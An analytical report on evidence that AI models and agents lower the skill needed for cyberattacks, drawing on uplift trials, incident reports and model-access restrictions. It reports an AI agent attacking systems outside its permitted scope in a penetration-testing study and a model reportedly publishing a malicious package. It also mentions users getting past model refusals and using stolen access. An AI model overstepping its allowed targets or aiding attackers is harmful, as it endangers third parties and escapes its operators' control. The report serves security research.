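The claim most relevant to less-skilled attackers is that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight. They had asked it to find an especially useful kind of flaw, one that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine over a network. An exploit for such a flaw can give an attacker the initial access that AISI's ranges provide from the start.

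The account is believable because it fits the other tests. No expert guides the model through AISI's ranges either. OpenAI checked for expert help more carefully when it had GPT-6 Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system. Its security experts could supervise the model for safety and check the results, but they couldn't offer ideas or steer the work. The model wrote a working exploit for the operating system within 12 hours and one for the browser after 29 hours.

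The experts then found that the browser they had given the model lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked the model to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. A novice might not have noticed the problem until the exploit failed against a real target, but could then have told the model and asked it to try again, which might have been enough.

The anecdote shows that a person can obtain an exploit without knowing how to write one, but not how often this works. Carlini and colleagues describe a search of another operating system that took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so someone who leaves a single run going overnight may well get nothing.

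The engineers also had advantages that most novices lack. They build software for a living, so they could set up the program they wanted to test, describe the task precisely and tell whether the result worked. They had "no formal security training" but may have learned some security on the job, and some of the company's security researchers were their colleagues. They worked for the developer, on its equipment, with no safeguards to block their requests.

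Members of the public can use Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, but when its safeguards flag a request as a cyber risk, they usually pass it to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this makes Fable 5.1 almost exactly as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.8. To get the capabilities the engineers had, a novice would need to get around the safeguards or gain access to the restricted version.

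Cheng and colleagues expect exploit writing to need far less expertise once models like Mythos Preview are widely available. That is a reasonable inference from the test scores, but no novices took part in the tests. Anthropic and OpenAI also differ on how much their models still need people. Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two risk tiers for cyberattacks, where a model still needs human input to complete a large operation. OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra in its highest tier, "Critical".

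The two verdicts are compatible because the companies use different thresholds. A model can reach OpenAI's highest tier by writing zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems without human help, while Anthropic's requires it to run whole operations by itself and develop new ways to attack. Neither definition specifies how skilled a person must be to provide the human input a model needs, and finding that out requires trials with novices.

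## Do people with little skill do better at attack tasks with AI?

In late 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, gave people a series of attack tasks and let half of the participants use AI chatbots. The chatbots made little clear difference, and almost nobody completed the harder tasks. In 2026 some of the same researchers gave those tasks to newer AI agents, which completed all of them with almost no human help. Both studies used AI that anyone could buy access to, so the results help show what novices could already do without a restricted model.

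### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares people who have AI with similar people who don't. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions:

1. People work on the tasks without AI, but with search engines and whatever else they would normally have.
2. The AI works on the tasks alone.
3. People work on the tasks with the AI.

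The researchers decide at random who gets the AI. If people chose for themselves, those who chose AI might be more motivated or more skilled, and so might do better even without it.

Vaccaro and colleagues then calculate an uplift ratio:

U = people's performance with AI ÷ people's performance without it

If 10% of people complete a task without AI and 30% complete it with AI, U is 3. If nobody can do the task without AI but some people can with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning sign, because the AI has given people an ability they didn't have at all. A second ratio compares people who have AI with the better of the two working separately:

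S = people's performance with AI ÷ the higher of people's performance alone and the AI's performance alone

If the AI in this example completes the task 60% of the time by itself, S is 0.5, so people get only half of what the AI could do without them.

A model's own score comes from the second condition. It can overstate what a novice could do with the model, because the novice may not know what to ask, may misread the answer or may give up. It can also understate this, because a person may notice a dead end that the model missed. In biology, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the models alone often did better still.

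Red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, can't replace a trial either. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these exercises usually end once the model produces harmful output, without checking whether a novice could use it or could have found the same thing with a search engine.

Trials have weaknesses too, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several that are particular to AI. People in the group without AI may secretly use it, which makes the uplift look smaller than it is. The developer may update the model during the trial. Each result applies only to the model version, tasks and kind of participant tested.

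Researchers also can't ask volunteers to attack real companies, so they use legal substitutes such as capture-the-flag tasks. The volunteers don't risk arrest or have to collect a ransom, so a trial is weak evidence of how many novices would try a real attack.

### Novices with chatbots

The Atlantic Council's June 2023 experiment was early and very small. Its DFRLab gave four people a week of security puzzles. Three had never written code, and the fourth had three years of coding experience. They used Google for some puzzles and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for others.

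ChatGPT helped less with open-ended problems than with single commands. One participant spent more than an hour on a wrong approach because ChatGPT gave an incorrect value. ChatGPT couldn't run code in that experiment, but it sometimes answered as if it had. Four people are too few to measure an effect, but the experiment showed how a novice could get stuck.

AISI commissioned a far larger trial from RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Half worked without AI, and the other half used it as a chatbot, with models that included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models. Participants had eight hours for challenges that involved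 networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Three of the challenges were complete attack chains.

On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI access among novices, and 5 points higher among participants with a technical background. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates of uplift for whole chains were generally not statistically significant, so differences of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

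Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trial had 40 novices in each group, and that 20% finished without AI and 38% with it. That 18-point rise would be large if it were real, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.5 to 37.5 points. The result would be compatible with AI having no effect, and also with AI nearly tripling the share of novices who finish.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a trial large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be dangerous. Detecting an 18-point rise from 20% with that probability would take roughly 160 novices in each group, about twice as many people as took part in RAND's whole trial. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend that anyone claiming AI is harmless first set the largest effect that would count as harmless, then show that the true effect is very unlikely to be larger. RAND's interval is too wide to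 show this, so its result is weak evidence of uplift but not evidence of safety.

Novices in the trial gained most from the chatbots on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would help throughout. They suggest that AI gave novices some basic skills, motivation to keep going, or both. Onboarding uplift may do little for the success rate on a long attack, because a novice can still fail at a later step. It could increase the number of people who take up attacking more, because a beginner who makes progress in the first hour has a reason to come back.

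Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't statistically significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people finish instead of giving up, their times would lower the AI group's average speed and hide part of the benefit.

Safeguards also hindered participants with AI. Half of them had at least one request refused, and 40% of those (about a fifth of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what novices gained from chatbots with safeguards on, and the gain might have been larger without them.

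In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues looked at smaller amounts of progress. They designed eight attack tasks that a novice might realistically attempt, divided each into steps, and had experts check that the steps were feasible. They first tested ten models from mid-2025. Most produced complete, working code, and the models rarely refused. Then 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with code from the models and some with only the internet.

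Novices with the code got 0.88 steps further on average than those without it (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. The evidence was weaker when Che and colleagues calculated the effect for each task and combined the eight results. They estimated a 59% chance that a random participant with the code would do better than a random one without it, with an interval from 46% to 72%. A 50% chance would mean no difference.

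Whether the extra 0.88 steps count as a finding depends partly on whether a false alarm or a missed danger seems worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* accepts only a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, where AI has no effect, for new claims about what AI causes. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the usual 5% because they think overlooking a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The result would meet the 5% threshold but not the 0.5% one. The 5% threshold makes more sense for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because the developer can relax a precaution later but may not be able to undo a release.

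Che and colleagues also found that weaker participants gained most. Among people who did tasks both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Some of this gain may be due to chance, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time, whatever tools they have. But RAND's novices also appeared to gain more than its technical participants.

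They are also compatible on the size of the effect, because a novice who gets one step further will still fail to complete an attack that has several steps left.

### The same challenges with agents

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and, four weeks later, a re-test that largely superseded it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that Anthropic sells to the public, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the AI cost less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

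The important difference between a chatbot and an agent is who does the work. A person using a chatbot has to describe the problem, understand the advice, carry it out, report what happened and notice when something has gone wrong, and a novice can fail at any of these steps. An agent carries out its own plan and gets the results directly, so the novice mostly has to state the goal.

An AI model that only gives advice may help a less-skilled attacker less than one that carries out the task itself. Even if the advice is correct, the attacker still has to be able to follow it.

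The models had also improved. The trial's best models dated from August 2025, while the re-test used AI from April 2026. RAND changed both the model and how it was used, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give people the newer models as chatbots or run the older ones as agents.

The re-test also included no new novices. RAND's researchers ran the agent, and because they knew the challenges, they may have been better than a beginner at telling whether it was stuck or just slow. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money. The reported times and costs may therefore be somewhat too low. Like AISI's ranges, the challenges had no defenders.

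Even so, the researchers contributed so little that their expertise probably explains little of the result. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. They admit that some people would find the installation daunting, but a chatbot can help with that. If they are right, the uplift ratio for the harder chains would be close to infinity, because almost nobody in the trial completed them. Researchers could test this directly, and fairly easily, by giving the agent to a new group of novices and counting how many finish.

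Sperisen and colleagues go further and say it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems now or very soon. This is plausible when the flaws are known and the network is badly run. It is less certain for companies that monitor their networks, because the challenges didn't test whether a novice's agent could avoid detection or recover after defenders shut it out.

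The two RAND studies also show how quickly trial results can go out of date. Vaccaro and colleagues expected this problem, since a trial can take months while models improve every few weeks. They suggest using old trials to predict the uplift from new models' test scores:

U ≈ β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + …

Each β is an estimate, from earlier trials, of how much the uplift changes when a particular test score rises. The method would save a lot of time, but it assumes that people keep using models in the same way. A formula fitted to chatbot trials could have badly underestimated the uplift once the model began doing the work itself.

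### What a person adds to an agent

If an agent can do a task from start to finish, a beginner and an expert should get similar results. The person's skill matters more when the agent gets stuck. The best evidence on this comes from a controlled study, although its participants weren't novices.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 penetration testers, who attack computer systems with the owner's permission and report the weaknesses they find. The researchers paired testers with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated network, and chose their own targets and methods. Experts scored each weakness the testers demonstrated by severity. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

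| Result | Testers without AI | Testers with the agent | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Demonstrated a weakness inside the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted area | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The tester with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be chance. The uplift ratio for the average score is about 2.5. The median score rose by a larger factor, from 13 to 56.5. The best score with the agent was 135, lower than the best score without AI, which was 158.

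Measured by score alone, the testers added nothing to the agent (S is about 0.87). But on its own, the agent spent its run collecting weaknesses on the outer part of the network and never got inside, while 13 of the 20 people using it did. One run can't prove that the agent needed a person, because an agent that got inside half the time would still fail in half of its runs. The records of what people did make that explanation more convincing, because they intervened 1,131 times, or about seven times an hour each, and in nearly half of these interventions they told the agent what to do next.

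Some of the useful interventions took little skill. In one case the agent reported that it had run out of options, the tester told it to keep looking, and it found a way in. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. A stubborn novice could do what the first tester did. Other interventions depended on experience. One tester noticed that a step was taking too long, which a novice would not have recognized, and asked the agent to investigate. The agent then found and fixed the problem.

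How much AI agents help may depend heavily on a team's experience. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day hacking contest run by Hack The Box, a security training company, in which 120 teams used agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did considerably better with agents, but less-skilled teams did worse with them. Hack The Box didn't assign the agents at random, so the less-skilled teams that used them may have been weaker to begin with. The contest also took place before RAND's re-test.

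By contrast, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a novice who found it easier to get started on capture-the-flag tasks with an agent. The study covers essentially one person, and there is still little direct evidence on novices using agents.

The contest may not conflict with the RAND results. If a task is just beyond what an agent can do alone, an expert can do the rest and a novice can't, so the expert gains more. Novices would gain most on tasks that an agent can finish by itself, where they can catch up with experts. This would also make the agent's own score a better guide to what novices can do than it was with chatbots. The score would still be an imperfect guide, because a novice may do worse than the agent alone by interfering at the wrong moment, or better just by telling it to try again.

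Agents could also make novices more likely to attack systems they didn't mean to, a problem that ready-made tools mostly don't cause. Yu and colleagues told everyone which systems they were allowed to test, but the group with the agent made 505 attempts on other systems, compared with 8 in the group without it. Four people accounted for most of the 505, but even without them, such attempts were much more common with the agent. Criminals don't have a permitted set of targets, but they may still want to attack one company and avoid a hospital on a connected network. A novice who can't follow what the agent is doing would have trouble preventing this, and might cause far more damage than intended.

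### What is left for a restriction to protect

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, its public models could already complete every challenge that had defeated RAND's participants a few months earlier. Sperisen and colleagues make this comparison themselves. For those tasks, keeping Mythos Preview from novices achieved almost nothing, because they could use the public models instead.

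A restriction only withholds the difference between two things:

what novices can do with the restricted model − what they can do with the best model they can get

The difference is close to zero for tasks that both models can do and for tasks that neither can do. It is largest for tasks in between. In April these included writing new exploits and completing a whole attack on AISI's simulated corporate network, since Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at both.

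So the restriction probably did more to protect companies that install updates promptly, because an attacker would be more likely to need a new exploit to get in. Companies that leave old flaws open for months were already exposed to novices using public agents.

None of these studies directly measured whether novices do better at attacks with a restricted model than with the best public agent. They either compared people who had AI with people who had none, or tested an agent without novices. To measure what restriction keeps from less-skilled attackers, researchers would have to give one group of novices the public agent and another the restricted model, and have both groups attack a network with defenders who respond.

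## Are less-skilled attackers using AI in real attacks?

At least some are. In early 2026 Amazon documented an attacker with limited skills who used ordinary commercial AI services to get into hundreds of firewalls. But few public reports contain this much evidence about an attacker's skill. Most describe states, established criminals or people whose skill outsiders can't judge. The best-documented cases all involve AI models sold to the general public.

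### The firewall campaign

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, in over 55 countries. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, gives the fullest account in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). Its investigators think the attacker was one person or a small group and probably wanted money, and they know of no link to a state.

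The attacker looked for firewalls whose login pages were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords, which worked where the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication. They didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls. There were probably fewer than 600 victims, because some organisations owned several of the devices.

A firewall's settings can reveal passwords and the layout of the network behind it. The attacker used programs written with AI to sort through the stolen settings, then used the passwords to enter victims' networks. At several organisations, they took over the system that manages staff accounts and copied all its credentials. They also targeted backups, as criminals often do before locking a victim's data for ransom, but AWS doesn't report any ransom demand.

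The attacker used at least two companies' AI models. One wrote programs and detailed attack plans, with time estimates and chances of success. The attacker used another to help move through networks they had already entered. In one case they gave it the full layout of a victim's internal network, along with working passwords, and asked how to reach systems they couldn't get into with their own tools. AWS says the amount of custom software would normally suggest a well-resourced team of developers.

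The attacker's own notes also show that they largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks, often because victims had installed the relevant fixes or closed the connections the attack needed. AWS concludes that the attacker couldn't build custom exploits, work out why an exploit had failed, or improvise when the standard approach didn't work. The notes on one victim describe its most important systems as "well-protected". When the attacker met good defences, they moved on to easier targets.

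AWS rates the attacker's underlying skill as low to medium, so the attacker wasn't a complete beginner. They could run standard attack tools, and their plans cited academic research on AI attack agents. Otherwise, they closely fit the description of a less-skilled attacker.

AWS says a campaign of this size would previously have required a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible, but nobody knows what this attacker would have achieved without AI. Criminals were trying common passwords on exposed devices long before chatbots, and ready-made tools could have handled that part of the attack. AI probably helped more afterwards, when the attacker had to make sense of many unfamiliar networks.

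Like the novices in RAND's chatbot trial, this attacker mostly failed at the harder parts. But RAND's volunteers had to solve the challenges they were given, while a criminal who only wants money can try thousands of companies and needs to get into only a few. This attacker could therefore do a lot of damage without learning to do the harder parts.

### The accounts that Anthropic banned

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with records detailed enough to show which attack techniques the user had sought help with.

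The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding together the threat the user seemed to pose, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues think AI is making it easier for attackers to carry out more sophisticated operations, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Better models may explain part of it too. If a user made the same request in both periods and the newer model gave more help, the second request would score higher. That would be real uplift, but it wouldn't mean that new people had started carrying out attacks.

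The study also tested whether more skilled users posed more risk. After removing the part of the score that measured skill, the researchers found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. Skill therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in that remainder (0.28 squared). The least-skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, which Davison (2026) reproduces in *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats*.

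The score doesn't measure whether attacks succeed, so it doesn't show that AI has made novices almost as dangerous as experts. Guru and colleagues designed it to show how concerning each case was even when some information was missing, so they add the three parts instead of multiplying them. Multiplying would give a score of zero to someone who had built a working attack program but hadn't yet used it. A novice can also ask for help with the same 16 techniques as an expert and then fail at most of them, as the firewall attacker often did.

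The users' requests suggest that most weren't relying on AI for the hardest parts of an attack. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used it to develop malicious software, but only 54 used it to move through a victim's network, one of the tasks novices need most help with. Anthropic may have banned other users before they got that far. The 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts.

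Lack of access to an agent doesn't explain the low number. Four-fifths of the accounts used Claude Code, the agent that later solved RAND's challenges. Guru and colleagues do say that more low- and mid-skill users sought help during live attacks in the second half of the year, but they don't say how many. This is the study's most relevant trend for less-skilled attackers.

### Fewer resources or less skill?

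Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 8 September 2026. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports the tracker's claim that AI lets attackers operate on a scale more typical of large, well-funded groups, such as those linked to states.

Its leading example is a criminal group called TeamPCP, which used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours. But TeamPCP was already skilled. It had been tampering with widely used open-source software since March and had developed its own malicious programs. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) adds that the six hours began after the group had broken into an organisation's cloud systems. A small criminal group may be skilled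 even if it has few staff and little money.

Google's report also covers groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea that use AI for research on targets, translation and malicious software. These groups find AI useful, but they had the skills to attack before they had it. The same is true of the Chinese state-sponsored group in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which got the maximum score of 100 in the study of banned accounts.

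Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days after Google's report, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It goes further than Google's report, saying that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". But most of the attackers in the table below had skill or experience before they used AI.

| Case | Attackers | What they did with AI | Evidence of a lower barrier to entry |
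|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall campaign (AWS) | One person or a small group with low-to-medium skill | Entered networks in dozens of countries | Good, for poorly defended targets |
| Attacks on European political organisations (Anthropic) | One French-speaking activist | Used a previously undocumented flaw on at least four websites | Possible, but the activist's skill is unclear |
| Spying from Hunan, China (Anthropic) | A group that included two computing students | Targeted about 50 organisations and searched for new flaws | Weak |
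| Data theft and extortion (Anthropic) | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a known criminal collective | Stole the data of about 200 organisations through one software supplier | Weak |
| Six-hour credential theft (Google) | TeamPCP | Planned, built and ran the campaign | None |
| Spying on Ukrainian and European targets (Anthropic) | A group linked to the Russian state | Rebuilt malicious software whenever security products detected it | None |

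Anthropic says the activist worked alone in the spring of 2026, using AI access stolen from other customers, and targeted political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist developed and debugged an exploit with Claude, which the firewall attacker couldn't do even with AI. They also took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

Anthropic presents the case as evidence that AI can turn "low-level" activists into advanced attackers, but it doesn't establish what this activist could do before using Claude. The activist built their own program for finding stolen access keys, which might mean that they were a good programmer or that a model wrote it for them.

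One of the students in Hunan had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. Their group therefore probably shows what AI can do for trained people at the start of their careers, rather than for novices. That is still worrying, since there are many more such people than experts, but it doesn't show that anyone with a subscription could do the same.

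The underground market for AI tools also provides some evidence. In 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group said this market was maturing and had lowered the barrier for less sophisticated attackers. A market shows that sellers expect customers, but not that those customers can complete attacks with the tools. Hughes and colleagues' study of underground forums gives reason to doubt that they can.

### What the incident database counts

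The largest public list of these cases is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website run by Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI. By 17 November it held 289 reports of attacks since 2023 in which someone had stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI reportedly did some of the attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
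| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The site grades the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI, rating 146 cases "confirmed", 110 "strong" and 33 "suspected". A confirmed case needs evidence from someone in a position to know, such as the model's developer, the victim or the main investigator. In a strong case, a credible security firm has usually inferred AI use from what the attackers left behind.

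A case can be graded "confirmed" even if the attacker was an expert or the attack was possible without AI. An expert's use of a chatbot to translate an email can count. The list also includes many frauds that didn't require anyone to break into a computer. All five cases from 2023 involve faked voices or faces, and one from 2024 is the fake video call used against the engineering firm Arup.

The rise from 80 reports to 177 is also hard to interpret. The number of reports depends on several things besides the number of attacks:

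reports = attacks × share using AI × share of those where someone notices the AI × share of those that someone publishes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 attacks a year. Attackers use AI in 20% of them, investigators notice it in 5% of those, and half of the noticed cases are published. This gives 10,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 50 reports. If investigators start noticing AI in 10% of the attacks that use it, the number of reports doubles to 100, even though attackers use AI no more than before.

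The share of reports in which AI did attack work is more informative than the total, because a general increase in reporting would raise the total without changing the share. The share rose from zero in 2024 to 16% in 2025 and 45% in 2026. But investigators and journalists may be more likely to write about an attack that an AI carried out than one in which it fixed some code, so the true share could be much lower.

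Miessler warns on the website that its figures show what people noticed and wrote up, which may differ from what happened. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), he says he has definitely missed some cases and got others wrong.

Miessler's second list may be better evidence of what a novice can get. It covers 154 freely available programs that let AI models run attack tools. Attackers have used 14 of them in real operations, and seven are linked to confirmed breaches. Guru and colleagues expect the software around a model to become the main difference between high-risk attackers and the rest, but if novices can download that software, they don't need the skill to build it.

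The companies that publish incident reports also have a commercial interest in them. AWS ends its report by recommending several of its security products. Anthropic and Google sell AI models, so reports of misuse may embarrass them, but also advertise how powerful their models are and how well they catch abusers. Anthropic says it chose its September cases because they were notable and new, so those cases can't show what typical misuse looks like.

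Independent confirmation would help, but only 57 of the 289 cases in Miessler's database have reports from two or more independent publishers. The companies may well have their facts right, since they have records nobody else can see. Their claims about what an attacker could have done without AI deserve more doubt, because the records rarely show that.

### How investigators judge skill

Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a skilled attacker. Anthropic argues that they no longer can, because AI can supply the sophistication. If so, investigators need evidence about the person behind an attack to tell whether they were an expert or a novice using AI.

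IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites, and its headline puts the cost at "just $50". The low cost doesn't show whether the hacker was skilled, because an expert can save money with AI as easily as a beginner can.

AWS had unusually good evidence about the firewall campaign because the attacker had left plans, notes and stolen data on a publicly accessible server. The notes showed what happened when the AI's instructions didn't work. AWS also treats the attacker's carelessness as a sign of limited skill, but that is weaker evidence than the failures in the notes. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who searched 1.8 million phone apps for hidden passwords and access keys, also left some of their own servers and keys exposed.

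The evidence may also be skewed because careless attackers leave more for investigators to find. The cases with the best information about skill are therefore likely to involve people who make mistakes. A novice who used AI to hide their activity well might never appear in a report, or might be mistaken for an expert.

An AI company can see what an attacker asked its model for, which other investigators usually can't. But requests can be a misleading sign of skill. An expert may ask for simple code because writing it is boring, and a novice may ask for an advanced attack without understanding the answer. How the user responds when the answer fails is a better guide. Someone who finds the mistake themselves probably knows more than someone who pastes in the error message and asks the model to try again.

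Age isn't a good guide to skill either, because some teenagers are very good at hacking. Miessler's database includes two cases from early 2025 in which teenagers reportedly used AI against Japanese companies, Rakuten Mobile and the operator of an internet café chain, but it lists the evidence of AI use in both as only "suspected".

### Familiar attacks, carried out faster

Many security researchers think AI is mainly speeding up attacks that defenders already know. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reviews research that security companies released around the Black Hat conference in August. Scam messages, stolen passwords, exposed services and badly configured systems remained central risks. In one set of completed investigations, 75% of cases involved problems with identity or access rights.

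The firewall campaign fits this description well. *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*, by Arete, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, concludes that AI made the attacker more efficient but didn't replace technical skill at exploiting systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) similarly describes the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report as "cheaper attacks, not new ones".

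But AI seems to have let the firewall attacker use old methods to do work they couldn't have done alone. So the evidence that attackers mostly use known methods doesn't show that the barrier to entry has stayed the same. It is more useful for deciding how to defend against them. Two-factor authentication and installing updates promptly would have stopped much of what this attacker did, whether or not AI was involved.

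The description is also becoming less complete. The activist used an undocumented flaw, and the group in Hunan found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a single month. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first case Google has found of an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. Such cases are still a small part of the public record, and none clearly involves a novice.

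An attacker who gets in with a reused password doesn't need a restricted model's ability to write exploits. If most AI-assisted attacks continue to work this way, keeping the strongest models from the public will prevent few of them, even if it prevents some of the worst.

### Has anyone attacked with a restricted model?

There is no well-documented public case of a less-skilled attacker using a restricted model in a real attack. The firewall campaign ended seven weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and the study of banned accounts covers only models that were generally available.

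In its September report, which covers the first months of the restricted release, Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models or its public Fable models. All the cyber cases in the report involved its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. People gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, but the report doesn't connect any attack with it.

Criminals want access to restricted models. One Russian-speaking attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and all of them failed.

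*AI agent system developers*, part of the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists a report that Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that compromised a real system. The entry describes the model itself as publishing the package, which raises concerns about the model's behavior but isn't evidence that a novice obtained and misused the model.

The lack of public cases is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that restriction works. Few people have access to a restricted model, so we would expect few cases even if the model were very useful to novices. Anthropic can also miss misuse, especially if it looks like ordinary security work. Outside investigators often don't know which model an attacker used. Miessler's database identifies the model in only 119 of its 289 cases.

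The firewall campaign gives some idea of what a restriction might prevent. The attacker had many potential victims, a way into many of their networks and enough motivation to keep going for over five weeks, but got stuck when they needed a working exploit or a new plan. Mythos Preview is much better at both than the public models of the time, so with it the attacker might have got further into the networks they abandoned. But the activist developed an exploit with a public model only a few months later, so an attacker like this may not have to wait for access to a restricted one.

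## What is limited access meant to achieve, and what has it achieved?

An attacker who can't get a restricted model today will probably get one as good later. Restricting the model gives defenders time, which helps only if they use it to fix flaws that the attacker would otherwise find. So far, Anthropic's programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, has found flaws much faster than anyone has fixed them.

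### From finding a flaw to closing it

A head start is supposed to work like this:

1. Defenders use the model to search important software for flaws.
2. Someone confirms that each flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
3. The finder reports it privately to the software's maker.
4. The maker writes, tests and releases a fix.
5. The people who use the software install the fix.

A flaw remains a risk until users install the fix. Until then, an attacker who gets a similar model can find the same flaw and use it, or can work it out from the fix.

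Suppose, with invented numbers, that confirming a flaw takes one month, fixing it takes three, and most users take three more to install the fix. If defenders find a flaw on the first day, most users remain exposed to it for seven months. If they find it in the fourth month, most users remain exposed until the eleventh. A six-month head start would protect hardly anyone before it ended, although it would leave less work to do afterwards. How long the head start lasts depends on how soon other developers catch up.

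Fixing these flaws does little at first to stop less-skilled attackers, who couldn't have found most of the flaws without a strong model. It helps mainly once those attackers can use a comparable model, because the model will then find fewer flaws left to exploit. The head start doesn't protect against reused passwords, which the attacker in the firewall campaign used to get in.

### Private reports with a deadline

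Security researchers have long reported flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker about a flaw in private and sets a date for publishing it. The secrecy gives the maker time to write a fix, and the deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the report. According to Anthropic, finders conventionally publish 90 days after discovering a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix comes out if the maker releases one before then. The wait after the fix gives users time to install it.

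Anthropic followed this convention for the flaws its models found, but Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced much shorter deadlines.

| How long Anthropic waits | Flaws reported before 2027 | Flaws reported from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Before publishing a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Before publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
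| Before publishing a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Before involving an outside coordinator if the maker doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Between the fix and the full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

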